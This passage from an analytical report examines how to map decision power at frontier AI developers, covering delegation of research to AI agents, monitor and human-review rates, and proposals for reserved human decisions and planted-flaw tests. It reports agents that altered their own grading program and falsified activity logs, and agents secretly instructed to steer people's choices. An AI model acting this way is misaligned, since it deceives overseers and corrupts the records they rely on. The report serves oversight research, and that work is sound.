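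The Brookings commentary proposes turning this informal influence into lasting rights. Employees could press for a representative on the company's board or for a works council, a body common in parts of Europe through which staff advise managers or negotiate with them. On a decision map, a council that only gave advice would belong under "proposes", and it would need the right to withhold consent to appear under "must agree".

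A single employee director could easily be outvoted but might still help the rest of the board learn what managers had left out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, better information would give the board more real authority. In 2023, an employee director might have warned OpenAI's board that the staff would revolt, or warned Altman that the board planned to dismiss him. Employees would also have to choose someone willing to challenge the company, and they might not if most of them want faster releases.

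Equity can make employees less willing to object. Someone with a large stake loses money if a delay lowers the company's value, and someone still waiting to receive shares may lose them by leaving. In Movchan's survey, 40% of those asked why they had kept quiet mentioned fear of losing equity. A stock-market listing can have the opposite effect on employees who are free to sell, because those who become rich no longer need the job. Anyone mapping power should therefore ask when employees receive their shares and can sell them, as well as how much they own.

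Automation is a more serious threat to their leverage, because developers will depend less on researchers if AI systems can do more of the research. One former developer employee told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might one day replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. The remaining researchers could become more powerful for a time, because the work would have to wait for their approval. But a professor in the same study expected companies to respond by trying to remove people from the process entirely. Employees who want a board seat or a right of consent would therefore do better to negotiate for it while they are still hard to replace.

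## Decisions passed to AI systems

AI agents now do much of the research that developers' employees used to do. If an agent chooses the experiments, or approves a step that a manager used to approve, a decision map that lists only people will overstate how much power some of them have.

### What handoff means

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to agents inside the company. Handoff is complete when agents build their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which has tested AI monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI.

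A developer can hand AI systems the work itself, the review of that work, or the decisions about it. Some decisions set direction, by choosing research questions and the experiments to answer them. Others authorise steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the step were a mistake, such as a costly training run or a release. On a decision map, an agent that sets direction belongs under "proposes", and one that authorises belongs under "must agree".

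Pistillo and colleagues think developers have handed most of the work to AI systems and are quickly handing over the review. Decision-making has been handed over the least, since people still set the broad direction and make the important decisions to go ahead or stop. The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that developers increasingly hand over safety assessments and deployment decisions. Its evidence is Anthropic's figure for work that the company's model Claude "leads", but that figure covers research tasks under human supervision, so it doesn't support the claim.

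According to the paper, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand. Safety reviewers read about 50 a week, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. But employees also check agents' work as part of their ordinary jobs. The Decoder reported that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so people were evidently still reading much of the code.

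Bottlenecks give managers a reason to hand over more. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl showed how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Applied to research, his law is:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Here h is the share of time spent on human steps, and s is how many times faster the other steps become. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If h is 0.8, even infinitely fast agents would make a session only 1.25 times faster, while removing the wait would make it five times faster. The company as a whole would gain less, because one employee can run several sessions at once.

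### Which decisions would stay with people

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a reporting standard with two layers, one for review and one for decision-making.

| Layer | What developers would report |
|---|---|
| Review | The share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss; the time from an agent's action to a flag, a human review and a fix |
| Decisions: setting direction | How autonomously agents do each type of task; how much computing power they can use without approval |
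| Decisions: authorising | Which decisions only people may make; how often people overrule planted bad proposals; any case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

Planted flaws have a precedent in airport security, where American officials project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them.

An incident at OpenAI in September shows why the time taken to fix a problem matters. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Either the team missed the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced in August, or the limit did not cover this kind of alarm.

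The paper does not settle which decisions only people should make. It asks developers to publish their own lists, and suggests that a standard one could include:

- approving a costly pretraining run or scaling up experiments;
- deploying a model internally or externally;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- choosing a saved version of a model as the basis for further development;
- approving, delaying or pausing work because of a risk assessment;
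- retiring or replacing a model.

Most of these decisions would already have rows on a decision map. Weakening oversight needs a row of its own, because someone who relaxes a monitor's settings changes what agents can do everywhere else. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which.

Reserving a decision for people doesn't guarantee that they make it independently. In a trial the paper cites, AI agents were secretly instructed to favour one option, and people chose it 86% of the time. In Dahl's terms, the agents' power is 86% minus the rate at which people would have chosen that option anyway. If that rate was 50%, M, Dahl's measure of power, would be 0.36.

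### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

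According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, so Anthropic's own models both gathered and judged the evidence. If they overstated automation equally in every month, the 26% would be too high, but the steep rise would still be real.

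The index measures tasks, so it cannot show who decides which tasks are worth doing. An average can also hide a line of research in which agents lead every step, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want figures for each type of task.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements and added that people still set its research priorities.

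Pistillo and colleagues report that by November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. This figure is weak evidence of who holds power, because an agent could work for a week on details that a researcher had already settled. OpenAI has not published automation levels, so nobody can compare it with Anthropic on that scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

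### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No outside group appears to have checked the 26% figure. The closest thing to an independent check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators saw internal data and interviewed staff over 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

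Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet driving progress. This is consistent with an index that places most work below AL4. Acceleration is therefore a poor measure of delegation, since a researcher who works twice as fast with an assistant may still make every decision.

In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and question framing.

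Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details could help others go faster, but accepted that it made METR's work harder to check.

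In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR accepted that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Somebody at Anthropic has to judge when a model crosses it, and a decision map should have a row for that judgement.

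### Entering an agent on a decision map

An agent can appear in the same columns as a person, but its entry also needs to include who gave it the instruction, what limits it works within, who reviews its proposals, and how often the reviewers reject them. If a written policy says that an agent's approval is enough, the agent has formal authority and the grade is "stated".

The instruction given to an AI agent helps to show who made a decision. A researcher who tells an agent to test 50 specific settings has chosen the experiments, but if the instruction is to make the model better at coding, the agent chooses most of them.

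The mapper should also record who set the limits and who can change them. Stix and colleagues proposed that developers create a team and a board to supervise internal deployment, which would make those people easier to identify.

AI monitors belong on the map too. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, a monitor checks every agent action before it happens, so it belongs under "can block" for single actions. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses many dangerous actions. It also doesn't measure how often people reject agents' research proposals, a figure neither company seems to have published.

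### Twenty proposals out of 200

Suppose AI agents at Larkfield, the invented developer, propose 200 experiments a day for its next model. An engineer must approve each one, but she has time to read only 20, at about 24 minutes each. She approves the other 180 unread so that the chips don't sit idle.

| Detail | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Head of training: find cheaper ways to train the next model |
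| Limits | 50 chip-hours per experiment; no access to models that customers use |
| Review | One engineer, who reads 20 of 200 proposals a day |
| Rejections | Two of the 20 she reads; none of the other 180 |

She approved 99% of the agents' proposals in the log, but most of them without reading them, so the approval rate is weak evidence that the proposals were good. She rejected 10% of those she read. If she chose which ones to read at random, about 18 experiments that she would have rejected after reading the proposal start every day.

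She has formal authority over all 200 proposals but real authority over only the 20 she read. Like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, she accepts the rest because stopping them all would be worse. The head of training and the agents share real authority over those 180, and the agents probably have more of it because the instruction was broad. The limits lower the stakes of each experiment, but together the unread ones can still use 9,000 chip-hours a day. The mapper should grade her approval as "stated" for all the proposals and "seen in use" only for those she read.

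Larkfield could make every experiment wait until she has read the proposal. She would keep her veto, but each day would add nine days of reading to the queue. She could instead skim all 200 at under two and a half minutes each, but she would probably miss more flaws.

An AI monitor could choose the 20 most doubtful proposals for her to read. If 12 of them were bad and she caught them all, eight bad experiments would start each day instead of 18. But the monitor would then decide what she read, and if it missed the same kind of flaw as the agents, she would never see that flaw. To guard against this, she could choose five of her 20 at random from the proposals the monitor had passed over. If 5% of those had the hidden flaw, she would have about a 23% chance of reading at least one on a given day, and a 99% chance over 20 working days.

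All this assumes that she recognises bad proposals. Her 10% rejection rate could mean that 10% of proposals are bad and she catches them all, or that 20% are bad and she catches half. Larkfield could find out by planting some bad proposals and counting how many she rejects.

### Whether leaders gain or lose control

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed was scattered among people who knew local conditions. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this obstacle because it can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and can help the head office process much more of it. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

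Their model has a head office and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. Contracts cannot specify how much effort each of them puts in, so effort depends on who owns the assets. Let λ be how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when the head office directs both cafés together. Let α be the fraction of that effort's value that a manager with one café could get without the head office. Leaving aside the local knowledge problem, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if:

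λ > 1 + 3α

With λ at 1.5 and α at 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.3 and centralising is worthwhile. With α at 0.3 it is 1.9, so the condition fails, although centralising might still be worthwhile for other reasons. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is better, because head-office ownership would bring the head office no gain and give the managers less reason to work hard. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, there is again a case for centralising.

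At an AI developer, the local managers might be research leads who know which experiments are promising. If AI agents recorded everything the leads' teams learned, the chief executive could rely less on the leads' advice when dividing chips among projects.

Pistillo and colleagues expect people to lose control instead, as agents produce more work than anyone can check and other agents do most of the checking. A chief executive who reads an agent's summary of 40 projects has more information than before but depends on the agent to select it. Both expectations could come true, with leaders gaining power over their research leads while losing it to the agents.

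Some measurements would help to tell them apart:

| Measure | If leaders centralise control | If leaders lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that research leads allocate themselves | Falls, and executives allocate more | Falls, and agents allocate more |
| Planted bad proposals that leaders reject | Most, even as the number of proposals grows | Fewer as the number grows |
| Time spent reviewing each important decision | Holds steady or rises | Falls |

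*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, which would help with the last row. Time alone is weak evidence, because better tools could let people check more in less time. The planted proposals would be the most useful test, since they would show whether leaders can still recognise a bad idea when an agent recommends it. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review agents' work. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

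## Where the methods fail when developers are the subject

Most of what outsiders know about power at AI developers comes from the developers themselves, including the figures on how much work their agents do. Researchers have long had similar trouble studying powerful institutions. In *Up the Anthropologist* (1972), the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", which meant studying people who held power as well as people who lacked it. She expected them to object that the powerful were busy, scattered and unwilling to let researchers in. She answered that anthropologists had won over many reluctant people abroad, and that those who could not live among their subjects could use documents and interviews instead.

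People who map AI developers work in much the same way, and they run into seven problems whichever kind of evidence they use. Each problem has only a partial remedy.

### Nobody has to answer

People who map AI developers lack the leverage that aid agencies get from their money. A researcher who asks OpenAI who approved a model may get only a link to its published framework.

Even a lender's leverage has limits. *Can aid bureaucracies think politically?* (Yanguas and Hulme, 2014) looks at how DFID and the World Bank used political economy analysis. The Bank's office in Bangladesh had a tradition of analysing how the country was governed, but circulated very little of this work because staff feared harming relations with the government.

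A mapper could look for a sponsor whom developers can't ignore. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists several ways governments can press AI companies, such as restricting their access to chips and electricity or requiring outside safety tests. The FTC's 2024 orders showed how much such a sponsor can obtain. But the paper also describes governments that rely on AI companies for economic growth, surveillance and weapons. Those governments may prefer not to publish an embarrassing answer. A large customer could make interviews a condition of its contract, but would probably keep what it learned to itself.

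### The company writes most of the record

A developer can give a misleading picture of itself without publishing anything false. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about the industry's influence on American AI policy. Nine described "information management", in which companies share facts selectively, withhold them, control who sees them, or mislead officials. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which includes supplying the measurements that other people then use. These counts don't measure how often companies engage in either practice.

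Both practices affect maps of power too. Anthropic published an estimate of how much research Claude leads, which gave reporters a figure to discuss. It has published no comparable figure on who sets its research priorities, so that question gets less attention.

The usual remedy is to look for records made for another purpose, such as a supplier's delivery notes or messages that a court later unsealed. Such records have been some of the best sources on OpenAI and its partners. But a lawsuit reveals only what is relevant to the claim, and most decisions never reach a court.

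AI agents have added a new difficulty because they may make a company's own records wrong without anyone there intending it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a United Nations scientific panel, report that agents under evaluation in July 2026 altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A separate system should therefore log what agents do, but even accurate logs would not have been enough in this case. OpenAI's engineers, who had full access, noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

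### Researchers depend on the companies they study

Many of the people best able to judge a developer work for one, used to work for one, or would like to. A researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic may choose a subject that won't embarrass the company, even if no one offers a bribe. Ten of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies could influence academics, for example by steering research agendas or promoting particular researchers.

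Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, measured how much research comes from the companies themselves. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The universities produced 795 of these and the companies 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Across all 9,439 papers, with credit divided by each institution's share of the authors, company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22.

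The study did not track anyone's funding or career, and its definition of governance research covers mainly how models behave, not who runs the companies. It shows that outsiders rely heavily on companies' research, but it does not show that money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies have data that nobody else can get, such as logs of how people use their models and reports of safety incidents. Strauss and colleagues add that when academics get access through a partnership, the company often has to approve what they publish.

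Funding from outside the industry would help, and so would requiring researchers to disclose past jobs, shares and pending applications. Researchers who are independent of developers can still have other interests. The 2025 study lists copyright among the subjects that researchers neglect, and one of its authors belongs to O'Reilly Media, a publisher. Funding does not always decide the result, however; DFID, for example, paid for Yanguas and Hulme's criticism of DFID. A ban on everyone with ties to a developer would exclude people who know a lot. Apollo Research, which wrote the most detailed account of how companies delegate work to agents, had tested monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic.

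### The people on the map can read it

Once a map is public, the people on it can change whatever makes them look bad. Suppose a mapper reports that Larkfield's product committee approves releases without hearing from the safety team. Larkfield could give the safety team a real say, or it could rename the committee, add a safety researcher who never speaks, and let the head of product settle matters privately beforehand.

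Companies have used labels in this way before. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how Facebook avoided media regulation by arguing that it was not a broadcaster, and how Uber's status as a "transportation network company" helped it avoid city rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect something similar if developers ever give an outsider the power to stop a model. A company could agree to this and then define the triggers so narrowly that the outsider could never use the power.

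A mapper can make it harder for managers to keep up appearances by following decisions instead of titles, and by choosing which releases to examine only after they have happened. Managers would then have to keep up appearances for every release, which may be more trouble than changing the procedure. But people who expect an examination may stop writing things down, just as some OpenAI staff avoided the chat channel about Helion.

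### Companies change during the study

A careful study takes months, and a developer can reorganise before it is finished. The World Bank began restructuring while Yanguas and Hulme were studying it in 2013, so their findings apply only to the period before the restructuring. Similarly, the answer to who could overrule Anthropic's trust changed between May and October 2026.

If a fixed fraction r of a map's entries goes out of date each week, the share still correct after t weeks is:

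Share still correct = (1 − r)<sup>t</sup>

If 3% of a map's correct entries went out of date each week, 60% of its earliest entries would still be correct at the end of a 17-week study, the middle of USAID's range. At 0.5% a week, 92% would still be correct. Nobody has measured the real rates, but entries about teams and managers probably go out of date much faster than entries about charters.

It makes sense, then, to check the entries that change slowly first and leave the fast-changing ones until just before publication. The mapper could also publish part of the map early and update it whenever someone important leaves or the company changes a policy. Updating takes more of the informants' time, and some of them will have left by the second round. An out-of-date map is still useful for explaining a past decision if every entry has a date.

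### Few companies and few informants

A researcher might want to know whether a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation makes release delays more likely. Of the six developers compared earlier, only Anthropic and OpenAI have one. The most favourable result would be that these two had each delayed more releases than any of the other four. There are 15 ways to choose two companies from six, so even if such bodies made no difference, this result would happen by chance one time in 15, or about 7%. Researchers often want that figure below 5% before they take a result seriously, so even the most favourable result would fall short.

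The companies aren't independent cases, because most of Anthropic's leaders came from OpenAI and may have taken habits with them. The mapper could instead compare one company with itself, for example Anthropic before and after April 2026, when directors appointed by the trust became a majority. But Anthropic also grew, had security incidents and prepared for its listing that year, and any of these could explain a change.

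The same small numbers make informants easy to identify. Yanguas and Hulme replaced names with three-digit codes but listed each informant's office and interview date. DFID's Ghana office had two governance advisers, so a colleague who saw a remark about governance from that office could make a good guess at who said it.

A description that seems vague can still identify a source. Suppose 40 people at Larkfield received a memo. Twelve were managers, three of those have since left, and one of the three now works for a rival. A report that quotes "a former manager, now at a rival, who saw the memo" has identified its source. Before publishing, the mapper should count the people who fit each description and remove details until several do. Readers then know less about how far to trust the source. A second researcher could check the notes in confidence, but readers would have to trust that person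 too.

### Using a developer's model to study the developer

Language models are an obvious tool for reading thousands of pages of filings and transcripts, but most of the best ones come from the companies under study. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to help decide which papers, including OpenAI's own, concerned safety. Anthropic had one Claude model rate how far other Claude models had automated the company's work. By contrast, Vertesi and colleagues stated that they had written their paper without generative AI.

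A developer might train its model to describe the company kindly, or the model might pick up the company's view from the many press releases in its training data. Such bias would matter more when the model judges whether a committee is independent than when it sorts papers by subject. Confidentiality is a simpler problem. Someone who uploads interview notes about OpenAI to ChatGPT puts them on systems OpenAI controls, regardless of its privacy terms.

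The mapper can test for favouritism by giving the model the same documents twice, once with its developer's name and once with a rival's:

Name effect = share rated favourably under its developer's name − share rated favourably under a rival's name

If a model rated 62% of committees as independent under the first name and 55% under the second, the name effect would be seven percentage points. But a model can often recognise a well-known document without the name, so a result near zero is only mildly reassuring. The mapper should also have people code a random sample by hand and compare the results. For interview notes, running a model with published weights on the mapper's own computer avoids the confidentiality problem. Such a model may be less capable, and it also comes from a developer, so a mapper studying Alibaba should not use Qwen.

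### When aid agencies studied themselves

A developer could map itself to avoid the trouble outsiders have. The experience of aid agencies suggests that access would be easy but that the findings might have very little effect. Yanguas and Hulme studied why two agencies seldom used political economy analysis, even though they had promoted it for a decade. They read hundreds of internal documents and interviewed more than 60 experts and practitioners. DFID's country offices rarely had formal studies for more than a tenth of their active projects.

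In *Barriers to Political Analysis in Aid Bureaucracies*, Yanguas and Hulme (2015) found few signs that staff at the World Bank and DFID disagreed with political analysis as a method. The obstacles were in how the agencies rewarded people and approved projects. One interviewee said that World Bank project teams "are paid to ensure that the money is disbursed", and political analysis slows that down. DFID required an extra quality review for politically sensitive projects, so staff who looked closely at the politics could delay their own work. Yanguas and Hulme named the pressure to spend and the cultures of the different professions as the main barriers.

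The research also depended heavily on who was in charge. Between 2009 and 2012, the World Bank's managers in Ghana commissioned a national study and several shorter ones, and brought in outside experts to discuss them. Then a new team arrived with other priorities, and a planned follow-up never happened.

The findings did not surprise agency staff. Yanguas recalled in a published conversation (Jordan and Yanguas, 2014, in *Political analysis*) that the researchers were "met with knowing smiles and nods" when they presented them. The staff then wanted to know what he would do about it. His research centre, ESID, answered in *Mainstreaming political economy analysis (PEA) in donor agencies* that the method's supporters would have to change the agencies, and might also have to accept simpler analysis, or less control over it, to have more effect.

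DFID paid for the study, and both agencies opened their offices to the researchers, but they resisted letting political analysis hold up a project. AI developers face a similar pressure to release models, and an internal study of who makes decisions could easily become another document that people read and agree with but do not act on. A developer that wants to use such a study should name in advance a decision that will wait for its findings.

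### Whether a map of people is a decoy

Vertesi and colleagues have a more basic objection to studying particular companies and their leaders. They describe AI as a project to assemble money, chips, data centres and political connections into a network that a small elite controls. In their view, the people building this network benefit when critics argue about something else. They call such distractions decoys, by analogy with a magician's misdirection, and discuss five:

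- arguments over what AI really is;
- the belief that its advance is inevitable;
- debates about which jobs it will disrupt;
- discussion of safety as a matter of technical details;
- regulation that strengthens the companies it applies to.

Their main example of the last of these is Altman's request to the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license AI developers. Rules that established companies help write can keep newcomers out. A decoy need not be deliberate, and well-meaning critics can help create one.

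The paper argues that chief executives are the wrong place to look for accountability. A founder who raises money comes to depend on a board that often includes investors' representatives, and on a chief financial officer who steers the company towards returns. Executives, investors, fund managers and politicians make the important deals in private. If a regulator restrains one company, the others can reorganise around it. The paper therefore argues for measures that affect the whole network, such as stronger competition law and higher taxes on capital gains.

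The description of boards fits some developers badly. Trustees without a financial interest choose most of Anthropic's directors, and Zuckerberg can choose all of Meta's. Vertesi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that special shares give some founders more control, but argue that these founders still need financial markets for legitimacy, staff and the means to build products. That is true, but founders still have a lot of freedom. Zuckerberg, for example, spent years resisting shareholders on children's safety.

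The quarrel over military use gives some support to both sides. Anthropic refused two uses of Claude. At about the same time, according to Vertesi and colleagues, Altman assured the public that the defence department would follow OpenAI's safety principles when using the company's tools in war. The two companies have similar suppliers and need similar amounts of money, so their different responses suggest it mattered who was running them. But if the Pentagon could get what it wanted from another developer, Anthropic's refusal may have had little effect on what the armed forces did.

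A decision map with a row only for Anthropic's refusal would miss this. The mapper could add a row for the Pentagon's decision to use AI in a given way and list every possible supplier under "depends on". If several developers could supply the model, none of them could block the decision alone. Rows like this would cover much of the wider network and still name the people who made each choice.

The decoys argument is also hard to test, because the paper counts it as a sign of the network's power both when critics are distracted and when they take part in trying to improve AI. Polsby's complaint about false consciousness applies here too. One possible test is whether a developer's decisions stay much the same after new leaders with different views take over. If they did, the network would be the better explanation.

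### Which problems are special to AI

People who study banks, drug companies or armies could fairly say that most of this is familiar. Powerful organisations everywhere refuse interviews, control their archives and employ the experts. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions while the firm approved its accounts, and that the American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Industries with few companies aren't new either, since Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners.

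The clearest difference is that AI developers make the tools used to research them. A historian of AI may soon depend on a developer's products to read records that those products wrote and might have falsified. Historians of Boeing don't depend on the company's products in either way.

Other differences are matters of degree. Strauss and colleagues point out that aviation and pharmaceuticals have independent testing and compulsory disclosure with no equivalent in AI, although California has since begun to require some disclosure. The need for a quick answer may matter more. Archives, trials and public inquiries can eventually correct a company's version of events. A ten-year wait may not matter for a study of banking, but someone who wants to know who can stop next month's release needs the answer before any of these sources could supply it.

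### Who could get better access

The FTC's orders and Musk's lawsuit forced the disclosure of some of the best evidence so far, but both were slow. California's disclosure law, already in force, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, should bring out information sooner. However, a developer can comply with California's law without revealing who approved a particular model.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 offers another possible source. The Associated Press reported that Trump and the heads of leading technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a promise to adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so what an auditor sees will depend on the terms each company agrees to. Wei and colleagues warn that an industry can capture private auditors as well as public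 regulators. A mapper should add an auditor to a decision map only when a company has named one and published what it may examine, and should list it under "can block" only if the terms let it stop something.

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer, have made more progress. But those at OpenAI reportedly had no access to internal messages in November, and METR could not publish much of the best evidence it saw at Anthropic.

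Anthropic has compared its plan for embedded evaluators to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for pay, has set steps for escalating a concern, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They suggest that developers pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to employ the evaluators. NASA sets a similar standard for software that astronauts' lives depend on, with a separate team that has its own managers and budget.

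Formal powers would not guarantee good supervision. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Mapping who holds power inside a developer takes less authority than supervising it. An evaluator who cannot stop a release could still find out who approved it, if the contract allows interviews, access to messages and publication without the company's consent. Evaluators mostly study what models can do, but with little extra work they could also ask in each assessment who could have stopped the model and when that person saw the test results.
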